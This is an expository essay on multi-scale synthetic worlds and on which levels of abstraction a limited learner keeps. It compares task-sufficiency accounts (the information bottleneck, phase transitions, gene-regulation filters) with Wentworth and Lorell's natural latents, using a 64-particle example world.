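# Multi-scale synthetic worlds and the level of abstraction a limited learner chooses

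## Worlds with several levels and learners that cannot keep them all

A gas has several correct descriptions, which differ in how much detail they keep. The fullest lists the position and velocity of every molecule. A litre of air at room temperature contains more than 10²² molecules, so nobody has ever written out such a list. A coarser description ignores single molecules and records the local eddies, which are whirls that form, drift and break up as the gas flows. An even coarser one describes the whole container with a few numbers, such as its temperature. An engineer checking whether a gas cylinder may burst needs the temperature but not the details of each molecule, while a fan designer needs to know about the eddies.

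A multi-scale synthetic world is an artificial data source that imitates this arrangement. Its designer chooses the hidden causes of the data and places them at several levels, from fine to coarse. A researcher then trains a learner, typically a neural network, on the data and examines which levels it has learned. A learner with limited resources has to drop some levels, and theories of abstraction disagree about which ones it will keep and what changes as its resources increase.

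### Levels, latents and coarse-grainings

The finest planted description of a world is its micro level, the coarsest is its macro level, and any description in between is a meso level. In the gas, molecules are micro, eddies are meso, and temperature is macro.

A latent is a hidden variable that helps generate the observed data. Suppose a programmer simulates a gas by choosing a temperature and then drawing a random velocity for each molecule, with high speeds more common when the temperature is high. If a learner receives only the velocities, the temperature is a latent, because it affected every velocity but the learner never observes it.

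A coarse-graining is a map, computed from the data, that groups many fine states into one coarser state. For example, averaging the kinetic energy of the simulated molecules gives the same value for many different arrangements. This average closely estimates the temperature the programmer chose when there are a great many molecules, but it may be far off when there are only ten. The chosen temperature is the latent and the average is a coarse-graining that estimates it, so a study that finds one of them in a network has not necessarily found the other.

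Simulations of fluids suggest that the meso level, the easiest to dismiss as a convenience, is more than that. Wolfram Science, the online home of Stephen Wolfram's work on simple programs, shows particles far simpler than real molecules producing ordinary fluid behaviour, including a pair of eddies. According to Wolfram, almost any microscopic rules will produce this behaviour if they conserve quantities such as particle number and momentum and the particles move randomly enough. Another model from Wolfram Science uses eddies instead of particles as its basic units. The eddies have discrete positions and interact by simple rules, and the result has much the same mixture of regularity and randomness as a turbulent fluid. The two are alike in general appearance, but Wolfram concedes that many details differ.

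johnswentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, go further and suggest treating an eddy as a recognisable object with a shape and a path through space, after some adjustment for the fact that eddies are not rigid. (The username belongs to John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

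### Measuring what a description keeps

To compare levels, researchers need a measure of how much each one retains. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value before anyone looks:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum is over the possible values of X, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads one time in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because a guess of tails is usually right. A coin with two tails has an entropy of 0 bits.

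The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability 0.1. Y has an entropy of 1 bit. Once X is known, the only uncertainty left in Y is whether the copy is wrong, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, so a copy that is right 90% of the time carries only a little over half of the information in the original.

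Mutual information is symmetric, so the original also carries 0.531 bits about the copy. Processing cannot increase mutual information, so if Z depends only on the data Y, Z has no more information about X than Y does. Coarse-graining the data can therefore preserve or lose information about a latent, but it cannot add any.

### Why researchers plant the levels

In natural data, nobody knows the true levels. A photograph of a forest contains leaves, branches, trees and the forest itself. If a unit in a network responds to trees, one researcher may conclude that the network has found the right level of description, while another may argue that it should have stopped at branches. Nothing in the photographs can settle the disagreement, so they can't be used to test a theory of abstraction in a way that both researchers would accept.

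The network's predictive accuracy does not settle it either. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from the problem, which it associates with the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have radically different internal structures. For example, one learner might store a table with the probability of every possible observation, while another stores a few hidden causes and the noise that separates them from the data. Both could assign the same probability to every observation, but only the second has anything inside it that corresponds to the causes.

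The designer of a synthetic world has a record of every latent behind every sample. A researcher can use this record to train a probe, a simple model that reads a latent from a network's activations (the internal numbers the network computes from an input). If a theory implies that the learner will keep a certain level and no trace of that level turns up, that is evidence against the theory. With natural data, a defender of the theory could reply that the data never contained that level.

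This advantage has limits. The designer's levels reflect human ideas about what a level is, and a learner might settle on some other coarse-graining that a probe for the planted latents would miss. A planted cause may also leave no trace in the data. If a copy is wrong half of the time, it is independent of the original, so no learner could infer one from the other. The designer's record therefore establishes what generated the data, but not what a limited learner ought to keep, which is the question the theories disagree on.

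### A world of 64 particles

The following world is small enough to analyse by hand, and it has all three levels:

- The global bit G is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- There are eight cluster bits. Each equals G, except with probability 0.1.
- Each cluster contains eight particles, which makes 64 in all. Each particle is a bit that equals its own cluster bit, except with probability 0.1.

The copying errors are all independent. The learner sees only the 64 particle bits (micro), so the cluster bits (meso) and G (macro) are latent.

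Each bit in this world is a fair coin on its own, and the structure is in how the bits agree with each other. A cluster bit carries 0.531 bits of information about G, as in the earlier example. A particle is two copying steps from G and differs from it when exactly one step fails, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A single particle therefore carries only 0.320 bits about G.

The whole arrangement has an entropy of about 34.8 bits, the sum of 1 bit for G and 0.469 bits for each of the eight cluster bits and each of the 64 particles. Over many samples, the best lossless code needs about that many bits per sample to record all 73 variables, so a learner with much less room must discard some information.

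The majority value among a cluster's eight particles is a natural coarse-graining. It maps 256 possible patterns onto two values. If a coin toss settles ties, this estimate differs from the cluster's true latent bit about three times in a thousand.

The definition describes a single snapshot, so any account that depends on forecasting also needs a rule for how the bits change from one moment to the next.

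### Four limits that all go by the name of capacity

Researchers speak of a learner's capacity in at least four senses, and much confusion comes from moving between them without notice.

One limit is the number of bits that the learner's internal representation can store. A designer can impose this limit by forcing all information through a narrow layer, or bottleneck. A layer of k on-off units has 2ᵏ possible states, so its mutual information with the input cannot exceed k bits. For ordinary activations, which are continuous numbers, the limit comes from noise, rounding or a penalty that the designer adds to the training objective. With a one-bit bottleneck in the 64-particle world, a learner could store its best guess at G, its best guess at one cluster bit or the state of one particle, but no two of these in full.

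Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the learner, and having too few restricts what it can compute even when it has ample storage. One bit can record whether more than half of the 64 particles are 1s, and a single threshold unit can compute that bit by adding up its inputs and checking whether the total exceeds 32. One bit can also record whether the number of 1s is odd or even, but no single threshold unit can compute it, even for two inputs. A description can therefore take little storage and still be hard to compute. Passing all 64 particle bits straight through takes no calculation but the most storage. A learner that is short of parameters may have to choose a level it can compute over one that would have been more useful.

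The number of training examples is a separate limit, because a learner with plenty of storage and parameters can still lack the evidence to tell a real regularity from chance. Suppose the designer made one cluster bit disagree with G 12 per cent of the time and left the others at 10 per cent. Suppose also that the learner could observe G and the cluster bits directly, which makes its task easier. After 100 samples, the difference between the altered cluster and any other is less than half the typical chance error in the comparison, but after 10,000 samples it is more than four times that error. With only 100 samples, the learner does well to use a description coarser than the true one and treat all the clusters as alike.

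The same issue arose with eddies. In a comment on johnswentworth and Lorell, tailcalled pointed out that eddies are rarer, more varied and shorter-lived than things like boulders, so a learner that sets up a latent only where it has a lot of evidence would be slow to acquire one for eddies. Wentworth replied that even an eddy is regular enough that a viewer can make a decent guess at a random quarter of a video of one when that quarter is covered. Both could be right, because Wentworth's test measures how well the visible parts of an eddy predict the rest, and a learner that has seen very few eddies may still not have formed the concept.

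Finally, dictionary size limits the tool researchers use to read a network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's activations using a few entries from a learned dictionary of features, which are recurring patterns in those activations. The researcher chooses how many entries the dictionary has. If a network tracks all 64 particles, an SAE with eight entries cannot represent each particle with its own entry, so its entries must represent something else, perhaps something coarser. An SAE with several hundred entries, applied to the same network, has room for every particle.

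A finding about one limit is therefore poor evidence about another. When a larger dictionary yields finer features, this does not show that a larger network would have learned them, because the network did not change. Extra parameters before a one-bit bottleneck may make that bit a better guess, but they do not let a second bit through. No number of training examples will teach a single threshold unit to distinguish odd from even.

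Comparisons between small and large commercial models are hard to interpret. A developer who adds parameters usually also adds training data and widens the layers, so a change in the model's concepts could come from any of the three. In a synthetic world, a researcher can vary one and hold the others fixed.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Interest in tests of this kind owes much to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth proposed in 2021. It combines three claims. First, for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains whatever is relevant to things far away from it. Second, these summaries are mostly the concepts people use in daily life. Third, a wide variety of minds and machines will come to use approximately the same summaries.

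Wentworth's Topos Institute slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, illustrate the claim about small summaries with the gas law PV = nRT, in which a few quantities (pressure, volume, amount of gas and temperature) replace long lists of molecular coordinates. They also give a numerical example in which the largest covariance singular value is about 5,000 times the next. These values measure how strongly two sets of variables vary together along successive independent directions, so nearly all of the shared variation lies along one direction. The example is good support for small summaries in this case, but it is not evidence about whether different learners would converge on them.

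Wentworth and Lorell cite everyday evidence for convergence. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already picked out most of the things a word might plausibly mean. Neural networks appear to contain many representations that people can interpret, and engineers have had some success in grafting and merging separate networks. But most of these networks learned from text and images that people produced, which may be why they resemble one another and us. Different languages often divide up the same subject differently, as do different academic disciplines, which is evidence against convergence.

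A planted world offers a cleaner test. Wentworth's original plan included one, which was to train a predictor in a simulated environment with known abstractions and then look for them inside the predictor. Limited capacity makes the test harder to pass, because a learner that cannot keep everything has to rank the levels by some standard, and two learners with different tasks or limits may well rank them differently. Every real learner is limited in this way, since it is small compared with the world it learns about.

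The hypothesis also matters for predicting the concepts of AI systems more capable than today's. If convergence holds regardless of the learner's capacity, a far more capable system would still have concepts such as tree and temperature, perhaps along with finer ones, and people could predict many of its concepts. If people rely on coarse concepts only because human memory is small, a system with more memory might abandon them. Wentworth and Lorell ask what properties an AI's internal concepts must have to guarantee that people can translate them faithfully.

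johnswentworth and Lorell lean towards the optimistic answer for an evolutionary reason. If the world contained whole types of natural concept that are alien to human minds, it would be odd that human minds had not evolved to use them. Linda Linsefors, commenting on the dialogue, suggested that some concepts may be natural in our world and yet useful only to a mind with much more working memory. Her example was the weather. People have always met it and have always had strong reasons to predict it, so if the concepts in weather simulations still strike most people as unintuitive, lack of exposure cannot be the explanation. The evolutionary argument does not answer her, because it assumes that such concepts would have been worth having in a brain of human size.

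If learners do converge on similar abstractions, that still needs an explanation. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's research programme, separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the Redundant Information Hypothesis, which describes those abstractions mathematically. The claim could be true even if this description is false, since redundancy is only one of several standards by which a limited learner might choose its level. On the task-sufficiency account, a learner keeps only the information that bears on its target. On the redundancy account, which Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents make precise, it keeps information that it could recover from many separate parts of the world, as a thermometer in any corner of a room gives the temperature of the whole room. On the simplicity account, it keeps the levels that minimize the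 total number of bits needed to state the model and the data given the model. On the self-prediction account, it keeps a level whose present state predicts that level's own future as well as the finer state would.

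## The task account: keep what the task needs

On the task-sufficiency account, whether a level of description is good depends entirely on its purpose. The gas cylinder and the fan needed different levels because their targets (what to predict) differed. The horizon (how far ahead to predict it) matters too. The fan designer needs the eddies to predict how the air will move in the next second. The temperature is enough to predict the state of the air in a sealed room a week from now, because today's eddies will have died away by then.

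The best argument for the account is that we can't tell whether a description is too coarse or too fine without a task that sets the target. A description is too coarse if it lumps together two states with different consequences for the target, which leads to wrong predictions, and too fine if it separates two states with the same consequences, which uses memory without improving anything.

### A prediction problem fixes its own description

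Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, gives an exact method for finding the coarsest description that is sufficient for a prediction task. It starts from a system with known, deterministic rules, an observable to predict and a horizon of H steps. For every micro state, the method lists the values that the observable will take from now until step H, then groups states whose lists are identical. Any description that predicts the whole list must keep these groups apart, and splitting a group further doesn't improve the prediction.

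The paper's worked example is an endless row of bits in which only the bit at position 0 is observable. At each step the system copies one hidden bit into position 0, and a separate part of the system, the context, determines which one. Suppose the next three steps copy the bits at positions 2, 5 and 2. To predict the observable over those steps, a learner needs the bits at positions 0, 2 and 5 and can ignore the infinitely many others. With a horizon of one step, positions 0 and 2 would be enough.

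Under this recipe, a longer horizon can split groups but never merge them, because it only adds values to each list. The eddies don't matter for the week-ahead question because it concerns a single later moment, not every moment until then.

The result is proved, but only for exact prediction in a deterministic system, with no limit on the learner's memory. A learner that has too little memory for the sufficient description still has to decide which part of it to give up.

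### Putting a price on storage

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, deals with noisy targets and limited storage. The learner computes its internal representation Z from the data X alone, so any information that Z carries about the target Y has to come through X.

I(X;Z) is the number of bits about the data that the representation stores, and it measures the cost. I(Y;Z) is the number of bits that the representation carries about the target, and it measures the benefit. Suppose that the learner must keep at least D bits about the target and should store as little as possible:

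minimize I(X;Z) subject to I(Y;Z) ≥ D

A standard way to handle such a requirement is to replace it with a charge of β for every bit by which the representation falls short. The learner then minimizes I(X;Z) + β(D − I(Y;Z)). The term βD is the same for every representation, so dropping it changes nothing. What remains is the information bottleneck objective:

minimize I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

The trade-off parameter β is the maximum number of bits the learner will store to gain one bit about the target. When β is 1 or less, the learner does best to store nothing, because Z can never hold more bits about the target than about the data. As β grows without limit, only prediction matters.

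### Why distinctions enter in jumps

A learner does not store a little more about everything as β rises, and a single cluster bit from the 64-particle world shows why. Let the cluster bit be the data and the global bit G the target, so that the two agree 90 per cent of the time. A perfect copy of the cluster bit takes 1 bit to store and carries 0.531 bits about G, or 1.88 stored bits for each useful one. A faint copy that is wrong 45 per cent of the time takes only 0.0072 bits but carries only 0.0046 bits about G, so the learner still stores about 1.56 bits for each useful one. Fainter copies have about the same ratio, because both quantities shrink in proportion to the square of the copy's correlation with the original.

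The learner therefore stores nothing until β passes about 1.56. Above that value a noisy copy is worth storing, and the copy quickly improves as β rises. At β = 2 the best representation stores 0.70 bits and carries 0.41 of the 0.531 bits available about G. If the data were a single particle, which is a noisier indicator of G, the threshold would be 2.44.

Real data contain many distinctions, each with its own threshold, the lowest β at which the learner keeps it. As β rises, the distinction with the lowest threshold enters first. After that, any other distinction is worth only what it adds to the first, so the thresholds of distinctions that overlap with it rise. Until β reaches the lowest remaining threshold, the learner only sharpens the distinctions it already has.

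*Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) gives the general condition for these jumps, which it calls phase transitions. Just below a transition, every small change to the best representation makes the objective worse, but just above it at least one small change improves the objective. Each change has a ratio of the information it adds about the input to the information it adds about the target. A transition happens where the lowest of these ratios, for the best representation at a given β, equals β.

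Under some technical conditions, this lowest ratio is 1/ρ², where ρ is the strongest correlation between any function of the data and any function of the target once the representation is known. For the cluster bit, with nothing stored yet, ρ is 0.8, which gives the threshold of 1.56. Wu and Fischer also conjecture that a task with k classes has at most k − 1 transitions. If they are right, a learner guessing G, which has two values, goes through at most one.

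They tested the condition on data of increasing difficulty:

- **A small table with three inputs and three classes.** They computed the best representation at each β and found two transitions, exactly where the formula put them. Other randomly generated tables matched about as closely.
- **MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.** They used four classes and deliberately made some of the labels wrong. The formula predicted three transitions. Networks began to learn two of the classes close to the predicted points but learned the noisiest class earlier than predicted. The order was correct, from the least noisy class to the noisiest.
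- **CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.** With 20 per cent of the labels wrong, their method predicted nine transitions. It placed the start of learning and the obvious early transitions well, but it seemed to miss later ones.

The researchers suggest that the mismatches on images may arise because the networks' objective only approximates the true one. The result for tables is strong because the calculation there doesn't use this approximation. The CIFAR10 result is weaker because the researchers identified the observed transitions by hand, and several predicted transitions are not visible in the curve for information about the target. Digit classes are alternatives to one another (a 3 is not part of an 8), so these tests support the claim about order but don't show that the levels of a hierarchy enter in steps.

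### Plateaus in gene regulation

Work on bacterial genes comes closer to a world with several levels. *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (Gökmen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies promoters, which are stretches of DNA that control how active a gene is. Each promoter in the study is about 150 DNA letters long, and proteins attach to it at binding sites that are typically about 20 letters long. RNA polymerase, the protein that copies the gene, has its own site, while other proteins help it (activators) or block it (repressors). The letters are the micro level, the binding sites are the meso level, and the gene's activity is the target.

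The data consist of thousands of versions of each promoter, typically with about a tenth of the letters mutated, and the gene activity each version produces. The learner is a set of n filters. Each filter adds up the mutations, weighted by position, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Together the filters can store at most n bits. Training adjusts the weights so that the filters carry as much information as possible about the gene's activity.

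The researchers first simulated promoters with binding sites that they had planted themselves. As they added filters, the information rose in steps and then levelled off:

| Planted sites | Filters at the plateau | What the filters pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Polymerase only | 1 | The whole site, although it has two separate parts |
| Polymerase and one repressor | 2 | One site each |
| Polymerase and two repressors | 3 | One site each |

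When the learner had too few filters, it merged sites. With only one filter for a polymerase site and a repressor site, it used that filter to cover both and gave them opposite signs, because damage to the polymerase site lowers activity and damage to the repressor site raises it.

The filters also grouped sites by function rather than location. In one simulation, a single filter captured two distant sites that block the gene only when proteins bind to both and bend the DNA into a loop. In another, which had two repressors, the learner needed only one filter if both had to be bound to shut the gene down, but two if either could do so alone. This is good evidence for the task account, because the effect on the target determined what counted as one unit.

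Gökmen and colleagues find that with many more filters, approaching one per letter, individual letters begin to get their own filters, because single letters still affect the exact level of activity. The plateau is therefore not sufficient in the strict sense. They write that stopping there "is a choice that stems from our own scientific goals". The binding sites capture most of what matters if the target is whether the gene is on or off. For predicting the exact activity, the plateau only separates a level where each filter adds a lot from one where each adds little.

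On real data, the method recovered the known layout of the *araBAD* promoter, which controls the genes *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. A position-by-position analysis showed at least five peaks, but the information levelled off at three filters, which matched two binding sites for an activator and one for polymerase. The researchers had steered the filters towards widths of 15 to 25 letters, the known size of a binding site. The real data therefore support the number and position of the sites, but only the simulations show that the method can find the right scale without help.

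### When different situations get the same response

Some learners also have to act, and a limited one may respond to different situations in the same way. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, model this with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compressing a signal while tolerating some error. Their agent observes a situation S, chooses an action A and maximizes

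average utility − (1/β) I(S;A)

I(S;A) measures how much the action depends on the situation. It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing. The penalty per unit of information is 1/β, so it is small when β is high.

In the simplest example, the agent faces one of two equally likely tasks and knows which. One action earns 1 in the first task and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, a third earns 0.7 in both, and a fourth earns nothing in either. When the penalty for using information is small, the agent picks the best action for each task. When the penalty is large, the agent always takes the 0.7 action and behaves as if there were only one task.

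The switch happens abruptly when 1/β is about 0.55. Their equations imply that the agent still picks the right specialized action about 86 per cent of the time just before the switch. Just after it, the agent never uses the specialized actions. The agent forms this abstraction by abandoning one strategy for another when the penalty for telling the tasks apart becomes too high, rather than by gradually blurring the two tasks together.

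*Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras, 2017) applies the same approach to planning a route around obstacles on a 4×4 grid. The agent can move or switch between a view of single cells and a view of 2×2 blocks, so it also decides which level of description to use.

Genewein and Braun say that the limit on information could come from scarce computing power, time or memory, or from small samples. Treating these as one limit keeps the mathematics simple, but as in the odd-or-even example, a learner can have enough storage and still be unable to compute what it needs. Their results are therefore most relevant to a learner short of storage.

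### Choosing a resolution region by region

A learner can use different levels of abstraction in different places. A robot's map might show open ground as one large square and a doorway in fine detail. *A Dual Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions* (Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) studies maps of this kind, called quadtrees. A quadtree begins as one square, and any square in it can split into four quarters. Each split adds detail and may add information about the target. The aim is to find the tree that minimizes the information bottleneck objective.

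A search that judges each split only by its immediate benefit can stop too early. Imagine a region with a fine chequerboard pattern. All four quarters have the same average shade, so the first split adds nothing useful and the search stops there, even though further splits would reveal the pattern. Q-tree search avoids this by working upwards from the smallest squares. For each square, it calculates the best net benefit from splitting that square and any of the squares inside it, and it splits the square only if that total is positive.

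As β rises, the best tree stays the same for a while and then gains one or more splits. Sometimes a square and the squares inside it all split at once. The chequerboard would go straight from a single grey square to its finest cells, and no value of β would make the best tree stop at the intermediate squares. Under the task account, the learner may therefore skip the meso level if it adds too little to the prediction of the target.

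Larsson and colleagues also compare a penalty on information with a quota, under which the search looks for the most compressed tree that retains at least a fixed amount of information about the target. They prove that the optimal values of the two problems coincide only when the quota equals the information in one of the trees that appear as β rises. For quotas between those points, the best tree may be one that no value of β produces. In their example, a map of 128 by 128 cells, the optimal values coincided only at a quota of zero. In experiments, a learner with a fixed limit may therefore go through different steps from one that is penalized for each bit it stores.

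### The prediction for growing capacity

The task account predicts that as storage grows, a learner will add distinctions in order of task value, which is how much each one improves prediction of the target, per stored bit, beyond what the learner already has. It will stop adding them once its representation is task-sufficient. In the 64-particle world, a learner whose target is G should never record the exact state of every particle, however much storage it has. A learner whose target is the state of particle 17 should store that one bit and nothing about G.

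The prediction that growth stops depends on a penalty for storage. Without one, a learner that keeps every particle does exactly as well as one that keeps only what it needs. Finding irrelevant detail inside a large network would therefore be evidence against the account only if something in the network's training had discouraged it from storing that detail. Most networks have no known storage penalty, so this part of the prediction is difficult to test on them.

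The target also has to be narrower than the data. When a network learns to reproduce its entire input, everything in the input is relevant. The account still predicts the order in which distinctions enter, but not that growth will stop early. If the target is a level's own future, the account starts to overlap with the self-prediction account.

### Does every new task need a new abstraction?

If the task determines the level of abstraction, a new task may require a different level. This is a serious problem for a learner that has already discarded the details. Someone who has kept only the temperature of a gas cannot work out where the eddies were. The task account also seems to conflict with experience, since people use the same concept of temperature for cooking, medicine and engineering.

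The gene study shows that the problem is real. Gökmen and colleagues analysed one *E. coli* promoter, *tisB*, under 39 growth conditions. The gene's activity in each condition is a separate target for the learner. The DNA was the same throughout, but the number of binding sites in the description ranged from one to three. Under hydrogen peroxide stress, the signal from a repressor site vanished, which fits the known biology because cells with damaged DNA stop repressing this gene. A description suited to that condition would leave out a site that matters in others.

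Defenders of the account can reply that tasks come in families, and that tasks in a family often share the same sufficient variables. In the 64-particle world, for example, a learner that stores the majority value of each of the eight clusters can answer all 2²⁵⁶ different yes-or-no questions about those eight bits. It needs a new abstraction only when a question depends on something else, such as a single particle.

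The *tisB* results also offer some support for this reply. A repressor site appeared in the same stretch of DNA under most of the 39 conditions, so a learner that had to handle all 39 would have good reason to track it.

Genewein and Braun show an agent forming a shared abstraction. Their agent coloured cells on a 3×3 grid in three tasks. Two of the tasks shared some of their best patterns, each with four coloured cells, while the third gave a higher reward for eight. When the penalty for using information was low, the agent used the same patterns for the first two tasks without losing any reward, but treated the third separately. When the penalty was high, it responded to all three in the same way and accepted a lower reward in the third. The researchers designed the tasks to overlap, so the result shows that a limited agent will exploit shared structure when it exists, but not how often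 real tasks have it.

The reply also depends on which tasks belong to the family. If the family includes every possible question about the world, the full micro state is the only description that serves them all, so the learner has no reason to abstract. A narrow family may leave the learner unprepared for the next task.

We also cannot always work out in advance which variables later tasks will need. Palessandro shows that for a finite deterministic system with known rules, an exhaustive search would eventually find them all, though it might take too long to be practical. For infinite systems, there may be no method. In one of the paper's models, each hidden bit becomes relevant only if a particular computer program eventually stops running, and no algorithm can decide this for every program.

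Shared variables therefore answer the objection well when future tasks are known or resemble past ones. But the task account takes the family of tasks as given and does not explain why so many useful tasks depend on the same few variables.

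## The redundancy account: keep what many parts of the world agree on

According to the redundancy account, many useful tasks depend on the same few variables because those variables have left traces in many places. A learner that stores a room's temperature can use it to answer questions about any part of the room, while the speed of one molecule helps with very few questions.

Wentworth and Lorell turn this idea into two conditions, mediation and redundancy. They call a latent that satisfies both conditions a "natural latent". The conditions apply to data already divided into parts, X₁ to Xₙ, such as separate regions of the room.

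### Two conditions and their errors

Mediation requires the parts to be independent of each other once the latent Λ is known:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

If the parts are independent given a latent Λ, then Λ accounts for everything they have in common. Real latents usually meet this condition only approximately. The error, ε_med, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the data with a code that assumes independence given Λ. With two parts, it equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information the parts still share once Λ is known.

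Redundancy requires every single part to determine the latent. The error, ε_red, is the most uncertainty about Λ that can remain after looking at just one part:

H(Λ | Xⱼ) ≤ ε_red for every j

Either condition is trivial to satisfy alone. A complete copy of the data satisfies mediation, because the parts share no further information once the copy is known. A latent that always equals zero satisfies redundancy, because its value is known without looking at any part. Mediation sets a minimum on what the latent must contain, and redundancy sets a maximum on what it can contain. Many data sources have no natural latent because no latent meets both conditions.

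Temperature is the standard example. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, the parts can be small regions some distance apart, each with a great many molecules. Any one region gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy nearly holds. Chaotic motion has scrambled nearly all the other information the regions once shared, so mediation nearly holds too. Single molecules would not work as parts, because the speed of one molecule is poor evidence of the temperature.

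Small changes to the latent break one condition or the other. If the latent includes the position of one molecule as well as the temperature, it still mediates, but a distant region contains no information about that position. If the latent records only whether the gas is above 50°C, it is usually easy to recover from any region, but it does not mediate, because the regions still share information about the exact temperature.

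An exact natural latent between two parts is a quantity on which they always agree and given which they are independent. The discussion under *Natural Latents: The Math* explains that if every combination of values has nonzero probability, an exact natural latent can exist only when the parts are already independent, and then it contains no information. In the 64-particle world any copy can fail, so every pattern of particles is possible. That world therefore has only approximate natural latents, and using them requires choosing how much error to accept.

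### What two agents can guarantee

The main theorem assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on how to divide their data about the world into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and on the probability of every combination of values. Each must also have a latent that satisfies mediation, but their models may otherwise be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

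Most of the proof is a simpler result: a latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Let Λ be the mediating latent and R the redundant one. With two parts and no errors, the argument has three steps:

1. Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
2. X₁ alone determines R, and so does X₂. Once Λ is known, R must therefore be independent of itself.
3. Only a variable with a single possible value is independent of itself, so Λ determines R.

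When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about R given Λ is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. The bound follows from two inequalities:

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(R;X₁|Λ) + ε_red

I(R;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + ε_red

The first holds because X₁ leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R. The second holds because R can add at most ε_red bits to what X₂ already reveals.

The theorem about Alice and Bob now follows in both directions. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates, so his determines hers. For the converse, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This is allowed because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must still be a function of Bob's, so X₁ alone must determine it. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each part, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each determines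 the other, so they contain the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the error bound with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because they are independent once the bias is known. The second batch also reveals the first batch's median unless the coin is nearly fair, and the average uncertainty left about that median is only 0.058 bits. The bound then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median.

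Bob can satisfy the theorem without forming any abstraction. If he memorises every particle in X₁, the temperature is a function of what he has stored, even if he never calculates it. The theorem therefore supports translation between agents much better than the claim that they will settle on the same level of abstraction.

Translation may also be impractical. *Natural Abstractions*, the 2023 critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner, points out that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A scrambled message can contain all the information in the original and still be useless to its reader. The critique predates this theorem, but the point still applies, because the theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't limit the work needed to carry it out.

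### Any one part, or all but one?

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* calls a latent strongly redundant if any single part of the data gives about as much information about it as all the data. The latent is weakly redundant if this is true of any set that leaves out just one part. For example, the unknown bias of a die rolled 1,000 times is weakly but not strongly redundant, because any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000, while a single roll gives very little information about it.

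A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Math* asked whether the conditions allow for statistical differences between groups, such as women being nicer than men on average. The reply was that the weak form allows them, because dropping one person from a large sample hardly changes the averages. The strong form requires something that could be learned from a single person, which is closer to a universal generalization.

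A numerical check in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* shows how much weak and strong redundancy can differ. The hidden quantity has a standard deviation of 1, and the data are 24 measurements of it, each with noise of 0.5. The quantity misses weak redundancy by 0.03 bits but strong redundancy by 2.14 bits. One measurement locates it to within about 0.45 and all 24 to within about 0.10, so a single measurement is much less precise than the full set, while 23 are almost as precise as 24.

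The results do not all use the same form:

| Result | What must reveal the latent | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| A mediating latent determines a redundant one | Every single part | Two or more |
| Alice can guarantee translation | Every single part | Two |
| Resampling finds a nearly optimal latent | Every single part | Three or more |
| Earlier posts on natural latents | All the parts but one | Many |

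The usual way to get from the weak form to the strong one is to group the parts. Wentworth and Lorell treat the first 500 rolls of the die as one part and the last 500 as the other, because either half gives a good estimate of the bias. When the latent is a continuous number, grouping can reduce the error only so far. Dividing the 24 measurements into two groups of 12 reduces the strong error from 2.14 bits to 0.49, but more measurements would not reduce it further, because the full set always has twice as much data as either half. Storing a rounded value helps because both halves will usually give the same rounded value, which is also why Carol's median works.

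The choice between the weak and strong forms of natural latent can change which level is selected. If each particle in the 64-particle world is a separate part, the weak form selects the meso level, but no good latent exists under the strong form. The eight cluster bits together satisfy the weak form because all 64 particles are independent given those bits, and if one particle is missing, the other seven in its cluster still reveal the cluster bit. They fail the strong form badly because one particle is poor evidence about the other seven clusters. G does not qualify either, because particles in the same cluster agree with each other more often than G can explain, and a single particle is only weak evidence of G.

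The third result in the table comes from a method for finding a natural latent without a proposed candidate. For each part, the method draws a new value from the distribution of that part given all the others, and the collection of new values is the latent. Information that many parts share survives because the other parts still contain it, while new noise replaces the private noise of each part. If any latent nearly satisfies the strong conditions, this one does too, with errors larger by at most a fixed factor.

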